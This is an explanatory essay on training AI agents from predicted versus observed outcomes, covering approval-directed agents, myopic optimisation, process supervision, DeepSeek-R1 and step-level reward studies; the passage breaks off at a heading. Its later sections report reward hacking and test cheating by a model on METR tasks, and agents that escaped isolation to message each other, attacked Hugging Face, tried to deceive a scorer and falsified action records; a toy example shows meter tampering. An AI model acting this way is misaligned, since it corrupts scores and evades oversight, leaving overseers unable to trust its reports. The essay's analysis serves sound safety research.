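# Judging AI actions by predicted or observed outcomes: what a supervisor can evaluate

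## What is the difference between rewarding predicted and observed outcomes?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from scores. The agent acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol, learned largely in this way, and developers now use the same method to train language models that write code and operate computers. The rules of Go determine the score, but most work has no such rules, so a person, a model, or a person assisted by models has to judge it. The general word for this judge is *supervisor*, though many authors write "overseer".

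A supervisor can judge an action in advance by its predicted outcome, or wait and judge it by its observed outcome. This choice determines how much the supervisor has to understand about the task and which of the supervisor's mistakes the agent will learn to exploit.

### An email and its reply

AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email. A supervisor who must score the email immediately has only its text to go on. A supervisor who can wait may give it a score of zero at first, then a high or low score once the reply makes it clearer how good the email was.

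Suppose the email goes to a possible customer and the agent's job is to win an order. The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts, including what the customer needs and what the two sides have written so far. The agent may see only part of it, since the customer's budget is not in the inbox. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes the state from the agent's *observation* of it. The *action* is the email. It leads to a new state, in which the customer has answered or kept silent, and the agent acts again, perhaps by quoting a price. The whole run of states and actions, from the first email to the order or the refusal, is a *trajectory*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state, and training changes that rule.

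A *reward* is a number for one step of the trajectory. Textbooks assume a reward function that gives this number for any state and action. When people supply the feedback, nobody has such a function. Metz and colleagues observe that in many real problems, writing a valid one is as hard as solving the problem itself. Developers usually train a second model to estimate the reward from people's judgements, then train the agent on those estimates.

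The agent's score for a trajectory, its *return*, is the sum of the rewards, usually with the later ones shrunk by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step and r₁ the reward for the next. Suppose an order worth 10 comes two steps after the email, nothing else earns any reward, and γ is 0.9. The return from the email onwards is then 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If γ is 0, the return is 0, because only the email's own reward counts and that was zero.

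Not every email brings an order, so the agent needs an average. *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, defines the value of an action in a state as the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy thereafter. Researchers write this *action value* as Q(s, a) and often call it the Q-value. If a courteous email leads to an order half the time and a pushy one a fifth of the time, their action values are 4.05 and 1.62. No single reward shows this difference, because both emails score zero on the day they go out. To learn it from experience, the agent has to solve the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. An order may result more from the price than from the opening email, and the agent needs many trajectories to separate the two effects.

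The phrase "following the policy thereafter" means that anyone who estimates the value of an action has to predict what the agent will do later as well as how the world will respond. For example, a good opening email is worth little if the agent goes on to insult the customer.

The supervisor who waits for the reply gives *reward feedback*, a score for what has happened, and the agent has to work out which actions led to it. In the example, the scores are 0 for the email, 0 for the quotation and 10 for the order. The supervisor who answers at once gives *approval feedback*, a score for a single action based on how useful the supervisor expects it to be. A perfectly informed supervisor would score the courteous email 4.05 and the pushy one 1.62, though a cruder scale would work if it kept them in the right order. Approval feedback is in effect the supervisor's own estimate of the action value,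 so the agent no longer has to assign credit itself, but the estimate may be wrong.

### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design for safe AI based on approval. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not need to rate any actions, though occasional real ratings could improve Arthur's estimates. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action best serves its objective, whether or not Hugh could see why.

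Christiano acknowledges a drawback of this design. In chess we want good moves, but Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, so the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of the two is weaker. Hugh might still want Arthur, partly because hypothetical ratings take little of his time. One Hugh can supervise any number of Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can think about each decision for far longer than the real one could. He can also judge much smaller decisions. If he rates how a chess program explores the tree of possible moves, rather than the move it finally picks, the program as a whole may play much better than he does. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants, and even hindsight. An Arthur that Hugh already trusts can help him supervise a more capable successor.

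In exchange, Christiano argues, mistakes do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals after a glance, the agent will be lackadaisical, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has also approved of hiding the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is worse, since it has a reason to conceal the error and resist correction. This argument rests on a thought experiment and is most persuasive for careless mistakes. Hugh may also rate an action highly because he has misunderstood it, and Christiano grants that an agent bent on maximising approval might find such actions and take them. His answer was to have approval govern Arthur's internal steps too, so that no part of the agent would look for errors in the ratings. He said that whether this is feasible was probably the most important question he was leaving open.

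Broadly, Hugh should give a higher rating to whichever action he expects to have better consequences, but this can lead Arthur to take reckless risks. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he estimates has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests two corrections and thinks Hugh should probably make both. Hugh can rate the action by what Arthur could have known at the time, which means giving a reckless crossing a lower rating even if the bridge was sound. He can also set ratings in proportion to the stakes, with a very bad rating for a collapse and only a small deduction for excess caution. If a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse 0 and an unnecessary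 detour 0.995, the detour has the higher expected rating, at about 0.995 against 0.99 for crossing.

The trap exists because Hugh rates an action after seeing its result, which Arthur doesn't know when he chooses the action. Arthur therefore has to guess the result to guess the rating. So an agent can base its choices entirely on approval and still have to predict outcomes itself.

### Two separate choices

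"Score it now" and "wait for the reply" each combine two choices that a designer can make separately. The first is what the supervisor knows when judging an action. *Foresight feedback* is a judgement made before the supervisor sees the action's consequences, and *hindsight feedback* is a judgement made afterwards. The second is how far, if at all, the training algorithm passes later reward back to earlier actions. *Myopic optimisation* trains each action only on its own immediate score, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards can influence the training of the current action, and it can be set anywhere between myopic optimisation and ordinary reinforcement learning.

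| | Each action learns only from its own score | Later scores also count towards earlier actions |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor has not seen the consequences** | The supervisor scores the draft email by how likely it seems to win the order. That score alone trains the email. | The supervisor scores every email as it goes out. The algorithm trains the first email on its own score plus the scores of the later ones. |
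| **The supervisor has seen the consequences** | The supervisor reads the whole correspondence, then gives each email a separate score, which alone trains that email. | The supervisor gives nothing until the order arrives, then rewards the order. The algorithm passes the credit back to the emails. |

Most discussion concerns the top left and the bottom right. The bottom right is *outcome-based training*, the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor never has to evaluate the email itself. The top left combines approval feedback with myopic optimisation. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, uses this combination.

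The other two combinations are less familiar but practical. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms don't use a reward until the trajectory has ended, so a supervisor often loses little by reading to the end before scoring anything. Ngo calls this combination, at the bottom left, "semi-myopia". The supervisor judges each email after reading the customer's replies, but the algorithm does no credit assignment over time. The supervisor has to do it instead, and can be misled by what the agent wrote in the correspondence.

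At the top right, the supervisor looks ahead and the algorithm adds up the judgements. People may set this up unintentionally. MacGlashan and others (2017), cited by Farquhar and colleagues, found that human feedback often contains foresight, and later work by Knox and others models it as an *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would ordinarily do. So people who are asked for rewards often give approval instead. If the algorithm treats these scores as rewards and sums them, it may count the same hoped-for order several times, once for every promising step towards it. Summing also gives the agent an incentive, which myopic optimisation removes, to send an early email that does nothing for the sale but makes the supervisor think better of later emails. That would be *reward hacking*, getting a high score through behaviour the designer would not want.

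*Process supervision* has no single place in the table, which explains much of the confusion about it. The term means feedback on each step of a piece of work, such as each line of a solution in mathematics, where researchers have studied it most. It specifies what the supervisor scores, but not whether the scores depend on observed results or how the algorithm uses them. If the supervisor judges each step as it comes, the method belongs in the upper row, and its column depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. Some automatic methods score a step by the results that follow it, so they belong in the lower row. Farquhar and colleagues exclude them from their own method for this reason.

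Christiano's proposal belongs on the left because Arthur picks one action at a time by its expected rating, without adding up ratings over later steps. Whether it belongs above or below is harder to say, because that depends on how Hugh forms his ratings, and Christiano allowed him to use hindsight.

### From approval to process

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) brought the idea to experiments with deep reinforcement learning. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues observed that standard algorithms assume a secure reward function and can do badly when an agent can tamper with whatever produces its reward. They combined approval with "decoupled" feedback, in which the supervisor evaluates an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. Corrupting the feedback then gives an action no special advantage in being approved. Ngo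 was a co-author, though in the same year he argued that myopic training has few safety benefits to offset its drawbacks.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, put the idea in a broader framework in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), and credited Christiano and Jonathan Uesato with most of the thinking. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems break a task into parts that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning in each part. In outcome-based systems, designers adjust all the components together to improve a final result. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by when they launched the James Webb Space Telescope, but they trusted it because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Stuhlmüller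 and Byun want AI systems to earn trust in the same way.

Their example of a business adviser is closest to the email. An outcome-based adviser learns to make trades, launch products and hire people from the returns that follow, so it comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. An adviser between the two imitates decisions that people chose in advance, and uses predicted long-term figures to choose among those that look about equally good. A search engine can be built in the same three ways. Its designers can tune the whole system until users rate the results highly. They can instead split a question such as "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a separate network to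 answer each. Or they can train those separate networks and use ratings from users only to set the weights that combine the answers.

Ought gives two reasons for supervising mainly the process rather than the results. First, nobody can collect results for thirty-year forecasts or policy decisions nearly as fast as they can collect clicks. Second, any measure of results becomes a target, and corrupting the measure may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the work. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and that it had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

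The spectrum is useful for describing whole systems but too coarse for this question. It runs roughly from the top left of the table to the bottom right, so both choices change at once, and comparing the two ends could not show which choice made the difference. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined a version of the proposal that was circulating by word of mouth as "process-based supervision". Farquhar and colleagues then tested the choice of algorithm on its own by using identical feedback for ordinary and myopic training.

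All of these designs still require prediction. Even outcome-based training would need it for plans that run over decades, since the feedback cannot wait for the results. For an email, the supervisor can reward either the email itself or the order it brings in. If the supervisor rewards the order, the supervisor needs only to recognise an order, and the agent learns from many attempts which emails bring one, including emails that the supervisor would never have thought of and some that the supervisor would have forbidden. If the supervisor rewards the email, the agent has no reason to learn a tactic whose merit the supervisor cannot see, whether that tactic is brilliant or dishonest. The choice therefore depends on whether the supervisor or the agent should do the predicting.

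## What does an agent gain, and what goes wrong, when it learns from results?

Recognising a good result is often much easier than knowing how to get one. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can count the board at the end and see who won, but even professionals disagree about the best move in the middle of a game.

On the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo played a stone where few professionals would have recommended. Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of the program, wrote on Google Arts & Culture that it "goes against all conventional teaching". AlphaGo won the game. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on professionals' ratings of single moves, the professionals would probably have rated this one low, and AlphaGo would have learned not to play it.

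According to DeepMind's description, quoted in Motherboard, AlphaGo learned from expert games and then by reinforcement learning on games against itself, and DeepMind combined this with a search through possible continuations. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the program must have learned the move's value in self-play. But the program might have missed the move, because chance partly determines which moves self-play explores. An agent that learns from results must try an action, or something like it, before it can find out that the action is good.

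Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game helped him win, and Google DeepMind says it was as unlikely as Move 37 by the same measure, so Move 37 doesn't prove that people can't find such moves. Go is also unusually well suited to outcome-based training, because an agent can't appear to have won a game without winning it.

*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) reproduces a passage by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement-learning textbook. They argue that when an expert judges an agent's actions in advance, the agent usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling", because it can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to come from the environment instead. Whether the ceiling is impenetrable depends on how much help the expert can get, but an expert working alone could easily have kept AlphaGo from learning Move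 37.

### Training on checkable answers

Problems whose answers a program can check are the closest thing developers of language models have found to the rules of Go. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained a language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on such problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the model's program on test cases. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

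For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and the algorithm compared each solution's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in a right solution more likely, including any harmless mistakes, and everything in a wrong solution less likely. This credit assignment is crude, and it works only because helpful steps appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. If all 16 solutions fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that can already succeed sometimes.

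After 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. DeepSeek had skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored. As training continued, the model wrote longer solutions and began to check its work and try alternative approaches without anyone showing it how.

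The model's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to make the reasoning legible. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in the version it released as DeepSeek-R1, and this slightly lowered performance. People who want to follow an agent's reasoning may have to accept worse results.

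### Do scores for each step help?

Researchers had already compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using mathematics because a person can usually tell whether a step is correct. The models are now old, but the study designs still help separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right final answer, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning. Some versions of the model started from a few examples in the prompt and trained only on solutions that reached the right answer. Others first imitated solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process-based feedback because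 it covers every step.

Most versions also used a *reward model*, a second model that estimates how good a solution is. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model learns from people's judgements of the steps. In the results below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and a reward model helped choose one.

| How the model learned | Reward model that helped to choose | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
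|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then scores from the outcome reward model | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then scores from the process reward model | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback give similar final answers, but that sound reasoning requires process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They compare 12.4% in the top row with 3.8% in the bottom row. But those rows also differ because the model in the top row never trained on a human solution. A model that imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers did as well as the one that trained on step scores, so most of the gap seems to come from the worked solutions. The measurements are also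 noisy. Depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake, the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the 3.8% from 0.5% to 7.1%.

The last row is an early example of choosing each action by its own score. The researchers treated every step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. The scores were based on labels from people, who marked the first step that was wrong or that made the correct solution unreachable without going back. Their judgement was partly a prediction, but an easy one because they had a reference solution.

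In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step feedback. They used a stronger model, far more human labels, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions and counted how often the pick had the right final answer. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

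These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used their large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers to judge solutions from a much smaller model. They then trained new reward models on its verdicts on steps, its verdicts on whole solutions, or a check of the final answer. Step verdicts gave the best results at every amount of data. The researchers also stopped labelling each solution at its first mistake, so step labels carried the same information as a whole-solution verdict for correct solutions and added only the location of the mistake for incorrect ones. That location removes much of the credit assignment the reward model would otherwise have to do.

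The whole-solution verdicts also worked noticeably better than the answer check. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and an answer check counts them as successes. So even for math problems with known answers, the result is an imperfect sign of good work.

Outcome feedback has since closed some of the gap. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model to check solutions, using 3,200 examples labeled only for the outcome. Because the model writes out its reasoning as it checks, it learns to find the faulty step without labels that identify it. Earlier checkers trained on outcomes had done poorly, but this one scored 77.7 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. A version that reasons at greater length scored 85.2, beating a 72-billion-parameter checker, GPT-5.4-Instruct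 and Claude-4.7-Opus, but not o1-mini. According to the paper, the method works because in mathematics the final result depends largely on whether the steps are correct. That dependence is weaker in sales, where a dishonest email can bring in a real order.

### A theorem about learning from totals

If step labels help, it might be because they contain information the learner needs, or only because current algorithms make poor use of totals. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a mathematical argument for the second explanation. They compare learning from the reward at every step with learning from only the sum of rewards for the same trajectories. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from the sums is no harder statistically, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps.

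The method has two stages. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to every action in every state, so that the rewards along each recorded trajectory add up as nearly as possible to the recorded total. If the same opening email appears in many correspondences with different prices, the totals gradually reveal how much each contributes. The learner then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the completed record to any ordinary algorithm. For a given policy, the gap between its true expected return and the return that the fitted rewards predict is, up to a constant, at most

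H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded trajectories, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the permitted probability that the bound fails. C, which measures *coverage*, is the largest factor by which the policy in question takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data.

Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would require coverage of whole trajectories, a much stronger requirement. For example, a recorded agent might toss a coin for each of ten decisions with two options, where earlier choices don't affect later situations. A new policy that always takes the first option takes each of those actions twice as often, so C is 2, but it produces its complete trajectory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often. With twenty decisions, C is still 2, while the factor for the whole trajectory exceeds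 a million. Jia and colleagues show that coverage measured by C is enough. Because of the factor H^(3/2), doubling the number of steps still requires eight times as many trajectories to keep the same bound.

The assumption about coverage is strong. If the recorded games contain nothing like Move 37, C is infinite for any policy that plays it, and the bound gives no guarantee. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that gather their own data and so have to explore. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals when some fixed distribution of data would cover everything the agent's policies might do. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of trials needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function, but only with the square of that complexity when the agent gets a reward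 for each step.

The theorem's other premise is that each recorded total is the sum of the true rewards. Jia and colleagues define both kinds of supervision this way, so their setting excludes supervisors who make mistakes and agents that profit from them. Suppose an agent wins an order worth 10 by promising a delivery date that the company can't meet, and the record includes only the 10. The mathematics still applies, but to the recorded reward, so the agent learns to make false promises with good statistical efficiency, and more data of the same kind strengthens what it has learned.

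The main result also does not compare predicted with observed outcomes. Its step rewards are true rewards for what has happened, not approval feedback. A second theorem in the paper is closer to such a comparison. It shows that an algorithm can safely add up the advantages of actions over any fixed policy, but that adding up action values can lead it to a worse policy. This problem arises in the email example, where the hoped-for order is counted twice.

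### When the score is wrong

DeepSeek's engineers saw this weakness in their own training. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning problems, whether to score steps or outcomes, because models learned to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Writing and general questions have no answer key, so for these they had to use a reward model trained on preferences. They used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they found that longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. The method that did so well on competition mathematics was therefore least reliable on the open-ended work that most people would want an agent to do.

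Fixed rules and tests are harder to fool than a learned reward model, but capable agents can get round them too. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It estimated the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. In many runs the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, for instance to uncover hidden tests or an expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

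METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts the same attempts as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, but so few long tasks remain that the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

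METR obtained the lowest figure only by finding out how the model had passed its tests. A supervisor who looked only at the scores would have arrived at a figure more than twenty times as high. The case for outcome-based training assumed that a supervisor could recognise a good result without understanding how the agent got it. With an agent like this, the supervisor also has to inspect the work, which removes some of the convenience of judging by results.

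A much more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

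Many of the tasks, 30–40% by one estimate, were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Within hours the agents had a method of producing the required answers without solving the tasks. They expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject answers reached by a forbidden route, so they went to enormous trouble to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read the record and would have given those answers full marks.

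The agents mistakenly expected the scorer to judge their process afterward, using records that they might be able to alter. Many of them looked for ways to falsify the records instead of giving up on the impossible tasks. About 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. A supervisor who waits for the results before judging each step gives the agent time to alter the evidence.

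### What caused the cheating?

The two METR investigations establish what the agents did more firmly than why they did it. For the attack, Wijk and colleagues inferred the motive from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most of this material was too long for people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although some of the attacking agents were copies of that model. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their view that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat fits the evidence well, but nobody has tested it by rerunning the evaluation without those tasks.

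Their investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not trace the cheating to the model's training either, and METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

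Outcome-based training is still a plausible cause. If a cheat earns the same reward as an honest solution, the algorithm reinforces whichever the agent finds. It also gives credit to any earlier steps that made the cheat possible, which MONA's myopic optimisation is meant to prevent. DeepSeek's observations are closer to direct evidence, since its engineers saw reward hacking develop during training, but this happened with learned reward models rather than fixed tests. Neither METR investigation compared agents trained with and without outcome-based rewards, so they can't show how much of the cheating is due to that training.

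Penalising an agent whenever someone detects it cheating is still outcome-based training. It rewards the agent when nobody detects cheating, which the agent can achieve by working honestly or by hiding what it does. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection.

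## Would the two kinds of feedback differ if the supervisor predicted perfectly?

A supervisor who predicted perfectly would score every action at its true action value. An agent that learned from those scores one action at a time would learn to make the same choices as an agent that learned from results. Richard Ngo made this argument in 2020 to explain why he doubted that myopic training would make AI safer. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper with Farquhar and colleagues, accepted the argument but thought the important difference was what happens when the supervisor makes mistakes.

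Ngo was mainly worried that making the supervisor do the predicting would slow AI development. He thought it would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. He wanted a clear safety benefit to justify such a delay, and he couldn't find one.

### Converting approval into reward

If an agent always acts as well as possible, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it:

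Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ stands for the actions available there. Researchers usually start with the reward R and work out Q. Ngo went the other way. Let M be an approval function, meaning any rule that gives a score to each action in each state. Put M in place of Q and rearrange:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

If chance partly determines the next state, the last term is an average over the possible next states. M satisfies the first equation for this reward, and it is the only function that does when γ is below 1. So M is the optimal action value for R. Ordinary reinforcement learning on R and myopic training on M therefore favour the same policy, which is to take the action with the highest M.

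Ngo inferred that myopic training doesn't by itself prevent dangerous long-term plans. If planning helps an agent find states with high reward, it also helps the agent find actions that a far-sighted supervisor will score highly. Shah agreed that training an agent myopically doesn't necessarily make it think myopically.

The conversion has practical limits because finding the maximum requires scoring every possible next action, which is easy for three actions but infeasible for every possible email. Ngo expected that anyone who could estimate action values well could still devise a nearly equivalent reward, while Shah agreed only for small sets of actions. The new reward also may not be a score for outcomes in the usual sense, because it can depend on the action as well as its result.

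Shah also asked why anyone would convert approval back into reward. The supervisor has already done the credit assignment, and the conversion forces the agent to do it again. The two methods have the same best policy, but they can take very different amounts of training to reach it.

The equivalence alone also doesn't show that approval leads to dangerous behaviour. The formula works even if M consists of random numbers, and we have no reason to expect an agent that follows random approvals to pursue power. Whether approval is safe depends on how the supervisor decides what to approve.

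### A machine, a quick gain and a false reading

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent has two options. It can *build* a machine, which earns nothing now but lets it earn 10 at the next step by running the machine. Or it can *take* 3 now, which ends the task. Building is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a perfect supervisor gives it an approval of 9, gives taking 3, and gives running the finished machine 10. The formula recovers the original rewards:

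- build: 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0
- take: 3 − 0.9 × 0 = 3
- run: 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10

Both kinds of training choose to build.

As a third option, the agent can *tamper* with the meter that measures the machine's output, which only makes the meter falsely read 100 at the next step. Outcome-based training treats the reading as a reward, so it values tampering at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the agent learns to tamper. A supervisor who has to score the action in advance and sees no use in it scores it near 0, even without realising that the agent is cheating.

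| | True value | Outcome-based training | Approval from a good predictor | Approval from a supervisor who underrates building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| **Take** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Tamper** | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **The agent's choice** | | Tamper | Build | Take |

The last column shows the downside of this protection. If the supervisor doesn't see what the machine is for and rates building it at 2, or anything else below 3, the agent chooses the option that scores 3 and misses a plan worth 9. With an accurate meter, outcome-based training would have found the better plan after a few attempts.

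The formula still makes the two kinds of feedback interchangeable when the agent can tamper, but they require different knowledge. Suppose the supervisor scores tampering at 0 in advance, but is fooled once the meter reads 100 and gives the next action an approval of 100. The equivalent reward for tampering is then 0 − 0.9 × 100 = −90, a penalty that exactly cancels the benefit of the false reading. To include that penalty in a reward function, a designer would have to know in advance that the agent could falsify the meter, whereas the supervisor only needed to see no point in the action.

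Ngo said that his equivalence applies only when the agent can't influence the training setup. He accepted that if the agent can raise its own feedback at certain moments, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it a reason to seek out those moments and myopic training mostly does not. He doubted that this would matter in practice, because an agent was unlikely to stumble on a way to tamper if even basic precautions were in place, so one that managed to tamper would already have wanted to. That argument is less plausible now than it was in 2020, because GPT-5.6 Sol has cheated on so many of METR's coding tasks, regardless of what taught it to cheat.

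### Do mistakes in approval do less harm?

Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score best, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Most simple rewards give a capable agent reasons to pursue *convergent instrumental subgoals*, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help it collect more reward. Approval encourages these subgoals only if the supervisor approves of the actions involved.

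When errors are small everywhere, approval has no better worst-case guarantee than reward. If every reward is wrong by at most e, the return of any policy is wrong by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ), and an agent misled by these errors loses at most twice that. If every approval score differs from the optimal action value by at most e, the agent may choose an action up to 2e worse than the best one at each step, and these losses also add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the limit is 20e in both cases. Any argument for approval therefore has to rely on the errors that supervisors and designers actually make, such as trusting a meter that an agent can falsify.

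Shah's example was a boat-racing game, described in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The designers wanted an agent to finish laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets on the way. The boat learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Shah said this wouldn't have happened with approval feedback, because a person wouldn't have approved of the circling. But his comparison also replaces an automatic score with a person watching. He conceded that a person giving rewards would probably have prevented the circling too, and then argued that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

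He cited *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) in support. The researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares, and to score every move from −50 to 50. They had programmed the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well in its first two runs. In the third run it always avoided the forbidden squares but took a longer route than necessary. People gave the same first step of that run an average score of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well.

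A fixed reward would have been the same in all three cases. People seemed to be judging whether the dog had improved, which is closer to the advantage of an action over the dog's usual behaviour. Within any one situation, advantage and action value rank actions in the same order, because advantage is action value minus a number that is the same for every action. So people do tend to comment on decisions when researchers ask for scores. But the participants already knew the right route. Ngo thought approval was natural for tasks like this and much harder for agents meant to find new strategies, where nobody knows the value of each action but people can still recognise a good result.

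### When an algorithm treats approval as reward

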